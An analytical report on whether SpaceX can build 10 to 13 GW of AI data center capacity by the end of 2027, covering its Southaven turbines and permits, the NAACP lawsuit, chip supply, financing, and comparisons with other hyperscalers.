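Gun Range is the best early test of whether SpaceX can meet its dates. Strebig (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*, reported that Southaven's aldermen approved a building of roughly 660,000 square feet on a former police training ground. SpaceX gave the city $40 million and 69 acres elsewhere for the land, which is almost certainly the site Musk calls Gun Range. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reported that about two months later Musk wrote that Gun Range was on track to be operating by the end of November. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether the site had opened on time.

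Musk's date was earlier than SemiAnalysis's estimate. The firm allowed about four months for Gun Range and wrote that no walls had gone up at the new sites as of September 14. Four months from then is mid-January. Opening one site two or even six weeks late would hardly matter for a plan that runs to December 2027, but the same delay at every site would.

Harress also asked SpaceX's AI division, eight Southaven officials and the state's environmental regulator about Spam, a site named after the meat plant it will eventually replace. None answered, and Musk then announced the site on social media. SpaceX can keep a site out of public view until shortly before it opens, so SemiAnalysis's list could be missing some sites.

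SpaceX has to put most of the 13 GW outside Memphis and Southaven. Bavto (2026), who writes for the data center directory Baxtel, doubted that the two cities could hold 15 GW. Baxtel counts 9.9 GW in operation across 245 facilities in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and SpaceX intends to install about that much in a single year.

SpaceX already owns land and employs builders at Starbase, its rocket factory and launch site in southern Texas, which solves part of this problem. SemiAnalysis reports that SpaceX is converting parts of its rocket campuses to data centers. TeraFab, a chip factory that Musk plans in Grimes County, Texas, is a more speculative site. SemiAnalysis infers from a recording of SpaceX representatives speaking to county officials that the factory will "likely also have a datacenter".

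Workers may be as hard to find as land. In early October, SpaceX offered employees 20% extra pay to work for six weeks at the Memphis or Southaven sites, and construction experience was an advantage, EconoTimes reported. SpaceX is also trying to buy hundreds of homes near Colossus II, partly to house construction workers. Musk told investors in October that he often spent four days a week in Memphis, working day and night to get Colossus II running, according to 金融界. His presence probably helps there, but he can't spend that much time at each of eight sites.

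On the same call, Musk argued that SpaceX has an unusual advantage because the team running the work had previously launched close to 90% of the mass the world puts into orbit. Rocket engineers are used to hard schedules and to making their own parts when suppliers are slow, but they have less experience with zoning boards. Charlie Hoots, the only Southaven alderman to vote against the Gun Range design, told Strebig that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished". Harress reported that voters in several parts of the country rejected data center projects on November 3. Those votes may limit where SpaceX can build quickly.

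### Electricity

SpaceX often identifies a site's power supply partway through construction, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. They counted more than 8 GW of power managed by Musk's companies, compared with more than 9 GW of data centers on the way.

The power shortfall is probably larger than 1 GW. If the 9 GW is critical IT power, the sites need 10.8 GW of supply at a PUE of 1.2, which is 2.8 GW more than SemiAnalysis could find. Musk wants SpaceX to have far more power than its chips require, but in November the known power was not enough even for the known buildings. SpaceX still had over a year to make up the shortfall, and SemiAnalysis may not have known about every turbine order.

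The grid could not supply enough electricity for Colossus II in time, as Gaffney reported, so SpaceX brought in gas turbines mounted on trailers and ran them in Southaven, just across the state line from the computers. It began with 18 in August 2025. By SemiAnalysis's count, it had 27 turbines producing about 495 MW in February 2026 and 69 producing more than 1.2 GW in July.

The state's list gives a higher total for July. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement with MZX Tech, the SpaceX subsidiary that runs the plant, lists 69 turbines whose ratings add up to 1,776 MW. The company expected them to produce 1,702 MW in mild weather. The expected output of the first 27 is 505 MW, close to SemiAnalysis's figure. SpaceX therefore added about 1.2 GW of generation at one site between late March and mid-July. At that rate, it could install 10 GW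 of turbines in a year at three sites, if it could buy or rent them and had permission to run them.

It cannot repeat this in Southaven. Under the order, SpaceX may not bring any more mobile turbines to the site, and each existing one has a date by which it must stop:

| Date | Mobile turbines still allowed | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,776 MW |
| End of August 2026 | 58 | 1,486 MW |
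| January 1, 2027 | 42 | 1,200 MW |
| End of March 2027 | 35 | 990 MW |
| End of April 2027 | 24 | 695 MW |
| End of May 2027 | 11 | 315 MW |
| After July 14, 2027 | 0 | 0 |

SpaceX is building a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines to replace them, according to a company statement quoted by the Memphis Flyer. If the plant is late, the site will lose nearly 900 MW between January and the end of May with nothing on site to replace it. Lin's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* cites court documents that put the plant's completion in early 2027, which would be soon enough. But "supply chain challenges" have already delayed some of the turbines, according to the state order.

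Even if the permanent plant is finished on time, it will be about 0.3 GW smaller than what the state allowed for the existing fleet after the August retirements, and about 0.6 GW smaller than the fleet's July peak. The new TVA grid connection, at almost 1 GW, would cover either gap and leave 0.4 to 0.7 GW for growth. After cooling, 0.3 to 0.6 GW of that would be available for computers, which is enough for about one more building of MiniHard's size. SpaceX is planning several.

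SpaceX can also move the retired trailers elsewhere, which SemiAnalysis lists as part of the company's plan. The 42 newest could supply about 1 GW of computers at a new site from the summer of 2027, though if some are rented, their owners may have other plans for them.

New permanent plants take longer. The state approved the one in Southaven in March 2026 after about seven months, and construction will have taken most of another year, for a total of around a year and a half from application to full output. At that pace, SpaceX would have needed to apply by mid-2026 to finish another large plant by the end of 2027. Texas or another state may move faster, and part of a plant can start before the rest is complete. Otherwise, SpaceX will need grid connections and more temporary turbines for much of the power it adds in 2027.

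### What the batteries can do

SpaceX will add to the 5.9 GWh of batteries at Colossus II, according to SemiAnalysis, which could make them the largest such installation in the world. They will not add to the site's supply over a week or a month. A battery stores electricity that a generator has already produced, and it returns slightly less than it takes in:

change in stored energy = (supply − demand) × time − losses

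Suppose the computers and cooling need 2 GW around the clock, and the turbines and grid provide 1.8 GW. The batteries make up the missing 0.2 GW, but they run out after

5.9 GWh ÷ 0.2 GW = about 30 hours.

After that, the batteries can't recharge because the site never has spare electricity. SpaceX would have to find another 0.2 GW of supply or switch off some computers.

Batteries reduce the generating capacity a site needs when its demand varies. If the site needs 2.1 GW for eight hot hours and 1.7 GW for the other sixteen, SpaceX would need a steady supply of only 1.9 GW with batteries, instead of 2.1 GW without them. The batteries would release 1.6 GWh during the day, and the site would have up to 3.2 GWh to spare for recharging them at night. Batteries can also supply power for a few hours when a turbine fails, so SpaceX could keep fewer spare turbines.

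This probably saves SpaceX a few tenths of a gigawatt of turbines at Colossus II. AI data centers run day and night, so batteries have fairly little variation to smooth out over a day.

### Permits and the courts

SpaceX ran all 69 mobile turbines without air permits. Mississippi's environmental department considered them "mobile sources", which are exempt from the usual permits, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for no more than a year. SpaceX did not have to tell the department when it added more. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reported that the company had 46 turbines by May, and that the department later let 13 run beyond their original twelve months, some by up to five months.

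The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in federal court in April. Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing it, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the suit concerns 27 turbines. The NAACP wants the court to order the company to stop running turbines without permits, install the best available pollution controls and pay a penalty for each day of violations. It argues that a trailer-mounted turbine parked in one place and running continuously is a power plant like any other.

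The Justice Department moved to join the case on SpaceX's side, arguing that a shutdown would harm national security, and the state agreed in its July order that running the turbines had not broken Mississippi's permit rules. But the company lost two rulings in October. On October 20, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department take part but rejected its claim that it could end the suit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30, Brown refused to dismiss the case.

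The second ruling threatens SpaceX's building method more directly. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reported that the court confirmed the NAACP's right to sue. Brown also found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved clean air plan, according to *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The company's exemption depends on the turbines being mobile sources. Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law, and the company has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case.

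The outcome of the suit may come too late to affect the 27 turbines it covers. They are probably the first 27 that SpaceX installed, which the state order already requires to stop by December 31, 2026. But the court's reasoning would also apply to the 42 newer turbines, and the NAACP has asked for an end to all unpermitted operation at the site. A court order early in 2027 could remove up to 1.2 GW before the permanent plant is ready. A ruling on Mississippi's plan would not determine how Texas treats trailers, but opponents in other states could try the same argument.

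Residents have also filed a class action over noise. They describe it as nearly constant and say it disrupts their sleep and lowers their home values, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Gaffney found that a $7 million sound wall had done little to help. In July, the company promised more walls, silencers and quieter turbines. The dispute seems more likely to cost SpaceX money, for example to buy the neighbors' houses, than to stop construction.

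### Chips

Even if SpaceX has the power, it needs 229,000 to 277,000 Rubin chips a month to add 10 GW in 2027. Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX had an "understanding" with Nvidia to receive "a very significant percentage" of its GPUs in 2027. This is encouraging because Nvidia decides who gets its chips first and Musk was speaking to investors. But the understanding may not be a contract for a fixed number of chips, and Musk didn't give a percentage or a delivery schedule.

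According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, SpaceX had actively considered Google's TPUs and AMD's chips before Musk announced that it would build only on Nvidia. Using a single design makes the data halls easier to plan and quicker to repeat, but as Bavto noted, a delay at Nvidia would also delay SpaceX.

SpaceX is adding some risk of its own by redesigning the Rubin rack so that the same computer can run on the ground and in its planned satellites. Musk expects the result to be "a radical simplification" of Nvidia's version. If he is right, installation should be faster. But a new rack design often has faults that engineers find only after installing many racks, and SpaceX would be introducing this one in its busiest year.

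In October, Musk saw power and cooling as the tighter limit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave a somewhat different warning the same week, about memory and logic chips. Musk had made a similar point to theirs in August, saying that memory output was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200%. Every Rubin needs a large amount of memory, so Nvidia can keep a promise to supply them only if it gets enough memory itself.

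According to 金融界, Musk plans to complete a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin chips by the end of June 2027. At 3.0 to 3.6 kilowatts each, the chips would need 1.3 to 1.6 GW, about a seventh of the 10 GW planned for the year. Musk did not say how many other chips SpaceX would have installed by the end of June, but if the cluster is late, SpaceX will be very unlikely to reach 13 GW by December.

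### Money

At SemiAnalysis's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, which covers chips, buildings and power, 10 GW costs $500 billion. Two other calculations give lower results. Heffernan cited an Epoch AI estimate of $48.7 billion for the 1.29 GW in Memphis, or $38 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX's AI capital spending from 2023 to June 2026 was about $42 billion, according to Bavto's table, and it had 1.4 GW by the end of that period, or $30 billion per gigawatt. Both lower figures reflect older chips, and a gigawatt of Rubins probably costs more. A range of $300 billion to $500 billion for 10 GW seems reasonable.

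SpaceX's capital spending is rising quickly but is still far below that level:

| Period | Capital spending, whole company |
|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $20.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $10.1 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $18.4 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $19.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026, company forecast | $35–40 billion |
| Average quarter of 2027, for 10 GW | $75–125 billion |

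In August, SpaceX told investors to expect spending of about $18 billion in each of the last two quarters of 2026. In October, it forecast roughly twice that for the fourth quarter, so it is clearly speeding up. But it also expects to add 0.8 to 1.3 GW that quarter, which would cost $24 billion to $65 billion at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. The forecast spending may therefore cover little beyond those additions. If SpaceX were already buying most of its 2027 equipment, the forecast would probably be higher, unless suppliers have agreed to be paid later.

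SpaceX went into this expansion with $75 billion from its stock market listing in June and $25 billion from selling bonds. Bavto put SpaceX's cash and securities at $100 billion in August. SpaceX made $8.8 billion in the third quarter before interest, taxes, depreciation and some other items. If the fourth quarter is similar and SpaceX borrows nothing more, it will start 2027 with around $60 billion.

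Renting out new capacity will pay for some of the rest. If SpaceX adds 10 GW evenly through 2027, an average of 5 GW will be in service during the year. SemiAnalysis assumes that it rents out half of its new computing. At the firm's prices of $30 billion to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, that brings in $75 billion to $125 billion, less the cost of running it. The existing business might provide another $35 billion. SpaceX would still have to find between

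$300 billion − $60 billion − $35 billion − $125 billion = $80 billion

and

$500 billion − $60 billion − $35 billion − $75 billion = $330 billion

from outside. The low end is about as much as its stock market listing raised, and the high end is more than four times as much. In practice the rent will probably be lower, because most of the new capacity is due late in the year.

SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to provide some of the money by financing the chips. SpaceX can also borrow against its rental contracts, and Johnsen told investors that the company recovers its investment in less than a year. Bavto pointed out that Johnsen did not say whether that investment includes the land, power and cooling or only the chips. Lenders may also worry about customers leaving. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Anthropic and Google can both cancel on 90 days' notice, so they could leave if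 prices fall, and SpaceX would still have to repay the debt.

Shareholders have already objected once to SpaceX's AI spending. In the second quarter it was 47.5% above what analysts expected, and the company's shares fell 14% after the report, according to Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*. SpaceX has since reported a third-quarter profit of $4.4 billion, so raising money may be easier than it was in August. The weakest part of the case that SpaceX can finish on time is that nobody has announced financing on the scale the plan needs.

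### The record so far

SpaceX has been a public company only since June, so there are few formal targets to compare with results. Most of its recent commitments are still open:

| Commitment | When made | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Run each mobile turbine for no more than 12 months | July 2025 | Missed for 13 turbines, with the state's permission |
| Over 2 GW of compute by the end of 2026 | August 2026 | 1.7 GW on September 30; target since raised to 2.5–3 GW |
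| Gun Range operating by the end of November | About November 1 | Unconfirmed |
| Spam operating in December | About November 1 | Due this month |
| Last mobile turbine in Southaven off by July 14, 2027 | July 2026 | Retirements due to have begun in August |
| 440,000-chip Rubin cluster by the end of June 2027 | October 2026 | Due in seven months |

SpaceX looks likely to meet its original target for 2026, since Johnsen expected it to be at or near 2 GW by the end of October. To meet the higher target, it must add at least 0.8 GW in the fourth quarter, nearly three times what it added in the third. Its supporting projects have been slower than its data halls. The turbines are late, and SpaceX has told local officials that it will resume work on a wastewater plant in Memphis by the first quarter of 2027.

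If SpaceX adds 0.8 to 1.3 GW in the fourth quarter and keeps up exactly that pace, it will finish 2027 with between 5.7 and 8.2 GW. To reach 13 GW, it has to keep accelerating. Starting from about 1 GW in the last quarter of 2026, it would need to increase its additions by roughly 40% every quarter:

| Quarter of 2027 | Added | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Second | 2.0 GW | 6.2 GW |
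| Third | 2.8 GW | 9.1 GW |
| Fourth | 3.9 GW | 13.0 GW |

On this path, SpaceX would install more than twice as much capacity in the last three months of 2027 as in its entire history up to September 2026. If the whole schedule slips by three months, SpaceX will have about 9 GW at the end of 2027 and reach 13 GW in March 2028. Given the late turbines in Southaven and the financing still to be arranged, a year-end total between 6 and 10 GW seems more likely than 13.

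## How the plan ranks against other companies' construction

If SpaceX adds 10 GW of computers in 2027, it will probably add more than any other company that year. It will still have less total capacity than Amazon or Microsoft, and almost certainly less than Google, because all three will start the year with several times its capacity. If SpaceX ends 2027 with a total of 6 to 10 GW instead of 13 GW, it will have built at the pace of a large hyperscaler or somewhat more slowly.

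### Six companies side by side

The table mixes measures and dates because the companies report their size differently. SpaceX publishes the power its installed chips draw, Amazon publishes the growth of its "power capacity", and Google publishes the electricity its data centers use. D marks figures the companies disclosed, including their own targets, and E marks estimates.

| Company | Installed total | Added in twelve months | Planned or expected for 2027 | Capital spending in 2026 |
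|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | E: 18–22 GW, end of 2026, measure unclear | D: 3.9 GW in 2025, power capacity | D: twice its 2025 power capacity by year-end; E: 7.5–9 GW added | D: $220 billion |
| Microsoft | E: 18–22 GW, end of 2026, measure unclear | E: about 6 GW in 2026, measure unclear | E: 7–8.5 GW added, measure unclear | |
| Google | E: 10.4–14.2 GW, end of 2026, critical IT power | E: 3–5 GW in 2026, critical IT power | E: 4–8.5 GW added, critical IT power | D: over $51 billion in the third quarter alone |
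| Meta | E: at least 1.5 GW, end of 2026, critical IT power | E: at least 1.3 GW in 2026, critical IT power | E: at least 1.3 GW added, critical IT power | |
| Oracle, with OpenAI | E: at least 0.9 GW, end of 2026, critical IT power | E: at least 0.7 GW in 2026, critical IT power | | |
| SpaceX | D: 1.7 GW, September 30, 2026, nameplate compute | D: 1.0 GW, year to June 2026, nameplate compute | D: 10 GW added, nameplate compute | D: $83–88 billion, including a forecast for the fourth quarter |

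(Blank cells are gaps in the table. They do not mean that the company keeps the figure secret.)

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote in a shareholder letter that Amazon excerpted on its website. On the July earnings call, Jassy said the doubling was on schedule and counted from 2025, according to StatementDog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Doubling in two years requires growth of 41% a year if the pace is steady, which is consistent with the revenue growth of over 40% that Amazon (2026) projects for AWS in both 2027 and 2028.

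Converting the percentage to gigawatts requires a starting total. Wells Fargo's February forecast implies that Amazon and Microsoft will each have roughly 18 to 22 GW at the end of 2026. The higher figures apply if Google has only 13 GW. Amazon would then add 7.5 to 9 GW in 2027. Microsoft would add 7 to 8.5 GW if it grew by 38%, the rate the bank's figures imply for hyperscalers as a group. All these estimates are somewhat high if the bank counts the power used by whole sites instead of by the computers alone.

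Google's row is estimated from its electricity use. The average load of its computers probably rises by 2 to 3.2 GW during 2026, which requires 3 to 5 GW of new capacity if average load stays at 60 to 70% of total capacity.

The figures for Meta and Oracle are minimums. They come from converting the compute in Epoch AI's June chart of large AI sites, which includes projections, into power at Colossus II's efficiency. The chart leaves out, for example, the ordinary data centers behind Facebook and Instagram, so Meta's real total must be well above 1.5 GW. For 2027, the chart shows Meta's Hyperion campus growing from zero to 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 1, 2028. That would take about 1.3 GW of Rubin systems, or more than 3 GW of the chips now in Colossus II.

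Oracle's additions in 2027 are especially hard to estimate because forecasts disagree about whether an entire campus in New Mexico will be ready that year. In June Oracle told investors that the campus would be ready for its customer, OpenAI, in the first half of 2027. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) forecast 2029. The campus depends on its own power supply. Oracle withdrew its applications for gas turbines in April, after the state had postponed a decision, and applied to use fuel cells instead. The fuel cells would still need gas from a pipeline that nobody has built, and the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land.

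### What the spending figures can tell

Capital spending is the easiest number to find but one of the least useful for ranking companies by capacity. Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July because memory had become more expensive, so the extra $20 billion did not add capacity. D'Innocenzio (2026) pointed out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the total also pays for robots and satellites.

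A company's spending in a given year also doesn't match the capacity it adds that year. Jassy told investors that Amazon starts paying for a data center two years before it can install servers, but buys the servers only a few months ahead. Its 2026 spending therefore covers both chips that are already running and buildings that will open in 2028. The gap is much shorter at SpaceX, which put up its MiniHard building in about five months, so a larger share of its spending becomes capacity in the same year.

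SpaceX's 2026 budget of $83 billion to $88 billion is about 40% of Amazon's. Fortune (2026) put the combined commitments of hyperscalers and cloud providers at more than $800 billion. These companies will spend more in 2027 too. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon expects a significant increase and that its capital spending was $75.9 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX as a whole spent $19.6 billion in the same three months.

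Amazon gave investors one figure that allows a more direct comparison of pace. In October, Jassy said that it was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That comes to

2.63 million seconds in a month ÷ 14 = about 188,000 chips a month,

just under the 200,000 a month that Musk expected SpaceX to bring online in late 2026. If SpaceX is keeping to that plan, it is already installing AI chips about as fast as Amazon. Many of Amazon's are Trainium chips of its own design, so equal numbers don't mean equal computing or equal power.

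### SpaceX's place in the ranking

SpaceX's position among the six companies changes a great deal with the measure:

| Ranked by | SpaceX's place | Ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| Installed total, end of 2026 | Fifth or sixth | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, possibly Oracle |
| Installed total, end of 2027, if it reaches 13 GW | Fourth or fifth | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, possibly Meta |
| Added in 2027, if it adds 10 GW | Probably first | Possibly Amazon or Google |
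| Added in 2027, if it ends the year with 6–10 GW | Probably second to fifth | Amazon, and some or all of Microsoft, Google and Meta |
| Percentage growth in 2027, if it reaches 13 GW | First | Nobody |

In total installed capacity, SpaceX currently ranks with much smaller companies. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, forecast 1.7 GW of active power for the end of 2026, the same amount SpaceX had in September. With 13 GW at the end of 2027, SpaceX would be either close behind Google or well behind it, while Amazon and Microsoft would each have about 25 to 30 GW by the bank's figures.

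Meta's position is the main uncertainty in the middle of the ranking. Wells Fargo's forecast leaves 20 to 25 GW at the end of 2027 for all hyperscalers other than Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If Meta has more than about half of that, it will match or exceed SpaceX.

Even if SpaceX meets its target, it is plausible but not certain that it will add more capacity than any other company in 2027. Amazon would add 10 GW by growing 41% if it had about 24 GW at the end of 2026, which is only slightly above the estimate in the table. SemiAnalysis's expectations suggest an even closer race. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the $300 billion to $500 billion SpaceX would need in 2027 was "on par with what we expect from AWS and Google". At their price of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy each company 6 to 10 GW. It might buy more, because Amazon and Google design many of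 their own chips and avoid paying Nvidia's margin on them, but some of the money will go toward buildings that open in 2028.

The gap also depends on which kind of power each company counts. SpaceX's 10 GW excludes cooling. If Amazon's "power capacity" means the supply to the whole site, the figure for its computers alone is lower and SpaceX's lead is larger. SpaceX also plans to add 20 GW of power and cooling in 2027, which would put it far ahead of every other company on that measure, but Musk called the goal difficult.

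In its third-quarter results for 2025, Amazon reported adding 3.8 GW in twelve months, which it described as more than any other cloud provider had added. SpaceX's target of 10 GW in a year is more than two and a half times as much. SpaceX could miss that target by half and still beat Amazon's 2025 figure, but Amazon will probably have exceeded that figure too by then.

### Why Microsoft's 10 GW is not 10 GW in 2027

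In the August SemiAnalysis article, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that Microsoft had contracted more than 10 GW, worth about $300 billion, in the first seven months of 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with SpaceX's 10 GW, which is a target for computers installed during 2027. Microsoft's figure covers agreements and construction starts, which are expected to contribute to capacity in late 2027 and in 2028.

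The count covers leases on data centers that other companies build, contracts with GPU clouds, construction starts on Microsoft's own sites, and binding agreements to buy electricity. These commitments become running computers on different schedules. A GPU cloud with a finished hall may deliver within months, while a site where construction has just started still needs a building, a substation and chips. An agreement to buy electricity secures only the power for a site. One campus may have both a construction start and a power contract, so an analyst must take care to count it only once.

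Delivery often comes long after signing. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros wrote that it can take more than four years to go from buying land to finishing a data center. Even quick projects tend to fall behind schedule. The developer DataOne planned to deliver 100 MW to Nebius, another GPU cloud, in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but had only about 25 MW energized in mid-December. DataOne had planned to finish its first 50 MW building in four months. It took 10 or 11, which SemiAnalysis still considered very fast.

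Most of what Microsoft adds in 2027 will therefore come from earlier commitments, and the firm says that Microsoft sharply cut back its leasing in late 2024. S&P Global (2025) reported that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is eventually supposed to reach 2 GW. Epoch AI's chart shows that campus roughly doubling its computing capacity to 890,000 H100 equivalents in February 2027, and an expansion in Abilene, Texas, giving Microsoft another 1.5 million by November.

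SemiAnalysis expects Microsoft to rent up to 3 GW from SpaceX to cover its 2027 shortage until the new contracts deliver. If it does, Microsoft's rent will help pay for SpaceX's expansion, and both companies' totals may include the same capacity.

### A fifth of the world's new capacity

SpaceX's planned 10 GW would be a fifth of the 50 GW of data center capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the world to add in 2027, or two-fifths of the investor Brad Gerstner's estimate of 25 GW. If the 50 GW doesn't include SpaceX's full target, the world total would be higher and SpaceX's share slightly smaller.

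Such a large share is unusual for one company, though perhaps less so than it sounds, because Amazon had a similar share in 2025. Wells Fargo's figures imply that hyperscalers added about 11 GW that year, and Amazon's 3.9 GW was roughly a third of that. The bank expects them to add 27 GW in 2027, and SpaceX's 10 GW would equal a bit more than a third of that.

SpaceX's share of the construction already under way is much smaller. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 60 GW under construction worldwide. Two weeks later, their firm put SpaceX at 3.6 GW, or 6% of that total. In June, the two largest hyperscalers together had more than 5 GW under construction, counting only US data centers they were building for themselves.

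SpaceX can turn 6% of the construction into 20% of the year's additions only by building much faster than everyone else. With 60 GW under construction and 50 GW finished in a year, an average project takes

60 GW ÷ 50 GW a year = 1.2 years, or about 14 months.

At that speed, the 3.6 GW that SpaceX has under construction would yield 3 GW a year, compared with 8.6 GW a year at MiniHard's pace of five months.

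This calculation ignores growth in the amount under construction, at SpaceX and elsewhere, and the additional time needed to install the computers. Still, it shows that SpaceX's claim to a fifth of the world's new capacity depends heavily on how fast it builds. If its new sites take as long as the average project, SpaceX needs about 12 GW under construction, more than three times what SemiAnalysis found.

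Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that companies had signed just under $1 trillion of binding data center leases in 2026 by mid-October. They also reported that American hyperscalers were starting more construction than ever before, and that two unnamed companies accounted for most of the increase. These projects compete with SpaceX for transformers, electricians, memory and, in most cases, Nvidia chips. If the world adds 50 GW, SpaceX's share looks more reasonable, but that competition also makes its 10 GW harder to build.

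### How much Google will add in 2027

The original comparison uses SpaceX's capacity at the end of 2027 and Google's at the end of 2026. By the time SpaceX reaches 13 GW, Google will have had at least another year to build.

If Google's capacity keeps growing at the rates that seem most likely for 2026, 38 to 60% a year, its total at the end of 2027 will be between

10.4 GW × 1.384 = 14.4 GW, and

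14.2 GW × 1.6 = 22.7 GW.

If Google starts at 13 GW and grows by 38%, it will add 5 GW and reach 18 GW. SpaceX's 13 GW would then equal 72% of Google's capacity. Across the whole range, that percentage runs from 57% to 90%. If SpaceX takes until March 2028 to reach 13 GW, Google will probably have added another 1.5 GW by then.

Google's spending is enough to add at least 4 GW a year. Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment topped $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026, D'Innocenzio reported. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that pays for about 1 GW a quarter. It may pay for more, because Google's own chips probably cost it less than Nvidia's would and the $51 billion doesn't cover buildings that Google leases. If Alphabet's spending rises to the $300 billion or more that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027, Google could add 6 GW that year.

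Adding up individual sites gives a lower figure. Epoch AI's chart shows six Google campuses adding about 2.6 million H100 equivalents in total by October 2027. Two-thirds of the increase is at a single site, Goodnight, which grows from 250,000 to 2 million in the chart. The total increase would need about 1.9 GW at the efficiency of Google's newest TPUs. All the Google campuses in the chart are in the United States, so Google's total additions should be well above 1.9 GW.

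Google could also build more slowly. Alphabet's shares fell sharply in October after it reported weaker growth than analysts expected and said it had burned through more cash. A shortage of memory or processors would slow Google too, though it would also affect SpaceX. Google would have to add almost nothing for a year to still have only 13 GW at the end of 2027, and nothing in its spending suggests that.

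If Google has 18 GW, SpaceX would need to add about 15 GW in 2027 to catch up. That is 50% more than the target Musk was highly confident of, but less than SpaceX would need to add to reach a total of 20 GW, which Musk gave a small chance.

### Owners, builders and users

All of these rankings assign each gigawatt to one company, but a large data center often involves several. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, and OpenAI uses the computers. All three could truthfully count the site as part of their capacity.

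Counting capacity by who built it favors SpaceX, because SpaceX develops its own sites while the hyperscalers lease part of their capacity from other companies. QTS, for example, developed one of Microsoft's largest sites, in Georgia. A ranking of builders would credit that site to QTS instead of Microsoft, and SpaceX's total would stay the same. SemiAnalysis claims that no company has ever built so much in such a time, so the fair comparison is with what Google and Amazon build for themselves. The capacity they lease belongs in a comparison of how much each company controls.

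Counting by user has the opposite effect. The next table covers the sites in Epoch AI's chart and uses Epoch's projections for the end of 2026. It includes Anthropic and OpenAI, which use many of the sites but own none.

| Company | Sites it owns | Sites it uses alone | All sites it uses, including shared ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Meta | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
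| Amazon | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| SpaceX | 1.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Oracle | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

(Millions of H100 equivalents. The last column counts a shared site in full for each of its users. Google's campuses count as its own because the chart names no outside user for them, although Google rents some of its chips to other companies.)

Amazon isn't in the ranking by user because Anthropic uses all three of the Amazon sites in the chart. SpaceX has no large site to itself, because Anthropic uses all of the first Colossus and shares Colossus II with SpaceX's AI division and Cursor, which makes software for programmers. Anthropic owns none of these sites, but depending on how much of Colossus II it uses, it may have more computing capacity at them than Google has at its 17 campuses.

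### SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google

Anthropic took over the first Colossus in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* (2026), the site suits Anthropic better than it suited SpaceX. It has both older and newer Nvidia chips, and when they train a model together, the fastest have to wait for the slowest at each step. Anthropic uses them to answer customers' queries, where the mix matters less. The site's 300 MW still count toward SpaceX's total, although SpaceX no longer runs its own models there.

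Google's contract began in October. SpaceX can deliver the 110,000 GPUs in stages until September 30, 2027, and Google pays less than the full $920 million a month until they are all running. If SpaceX misses that date by more than a month, Google may either cancel or keep the GPUs it has received at a proportionally lower price. After December 31, 2027, which is also SpaceX's deadline for 13 GW, either company can end the contract without a reason by giving 90 days' notice.

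The price shows how badly Google wants the capacity. At the full rate, it pays

$920 million × 12 ÷ 110,000 = about $100,000 per GPU per year,

or $11.50 an hour. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues used $3 an hour as a cautious estimate of what it costs to rent a GPU elsewhere. Google builds more data centers than almost anyone, and it is still paying nearly four times that rate for chips it can have soon.

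Reuters estimated that the Google and Anthropic contracts together would bring SpaceX more than $25 billion a year, Tom's Hardware reported. Google's share is $11 billion, so Anthropic would be paying at least $14 billion, or roughly $1.2 billion a month. The hardware earning that money, the first Colossus and Google's GPUs, needs only about 0.5 GW, less than a twentieth of the 13 GW in SpaceX's plan.

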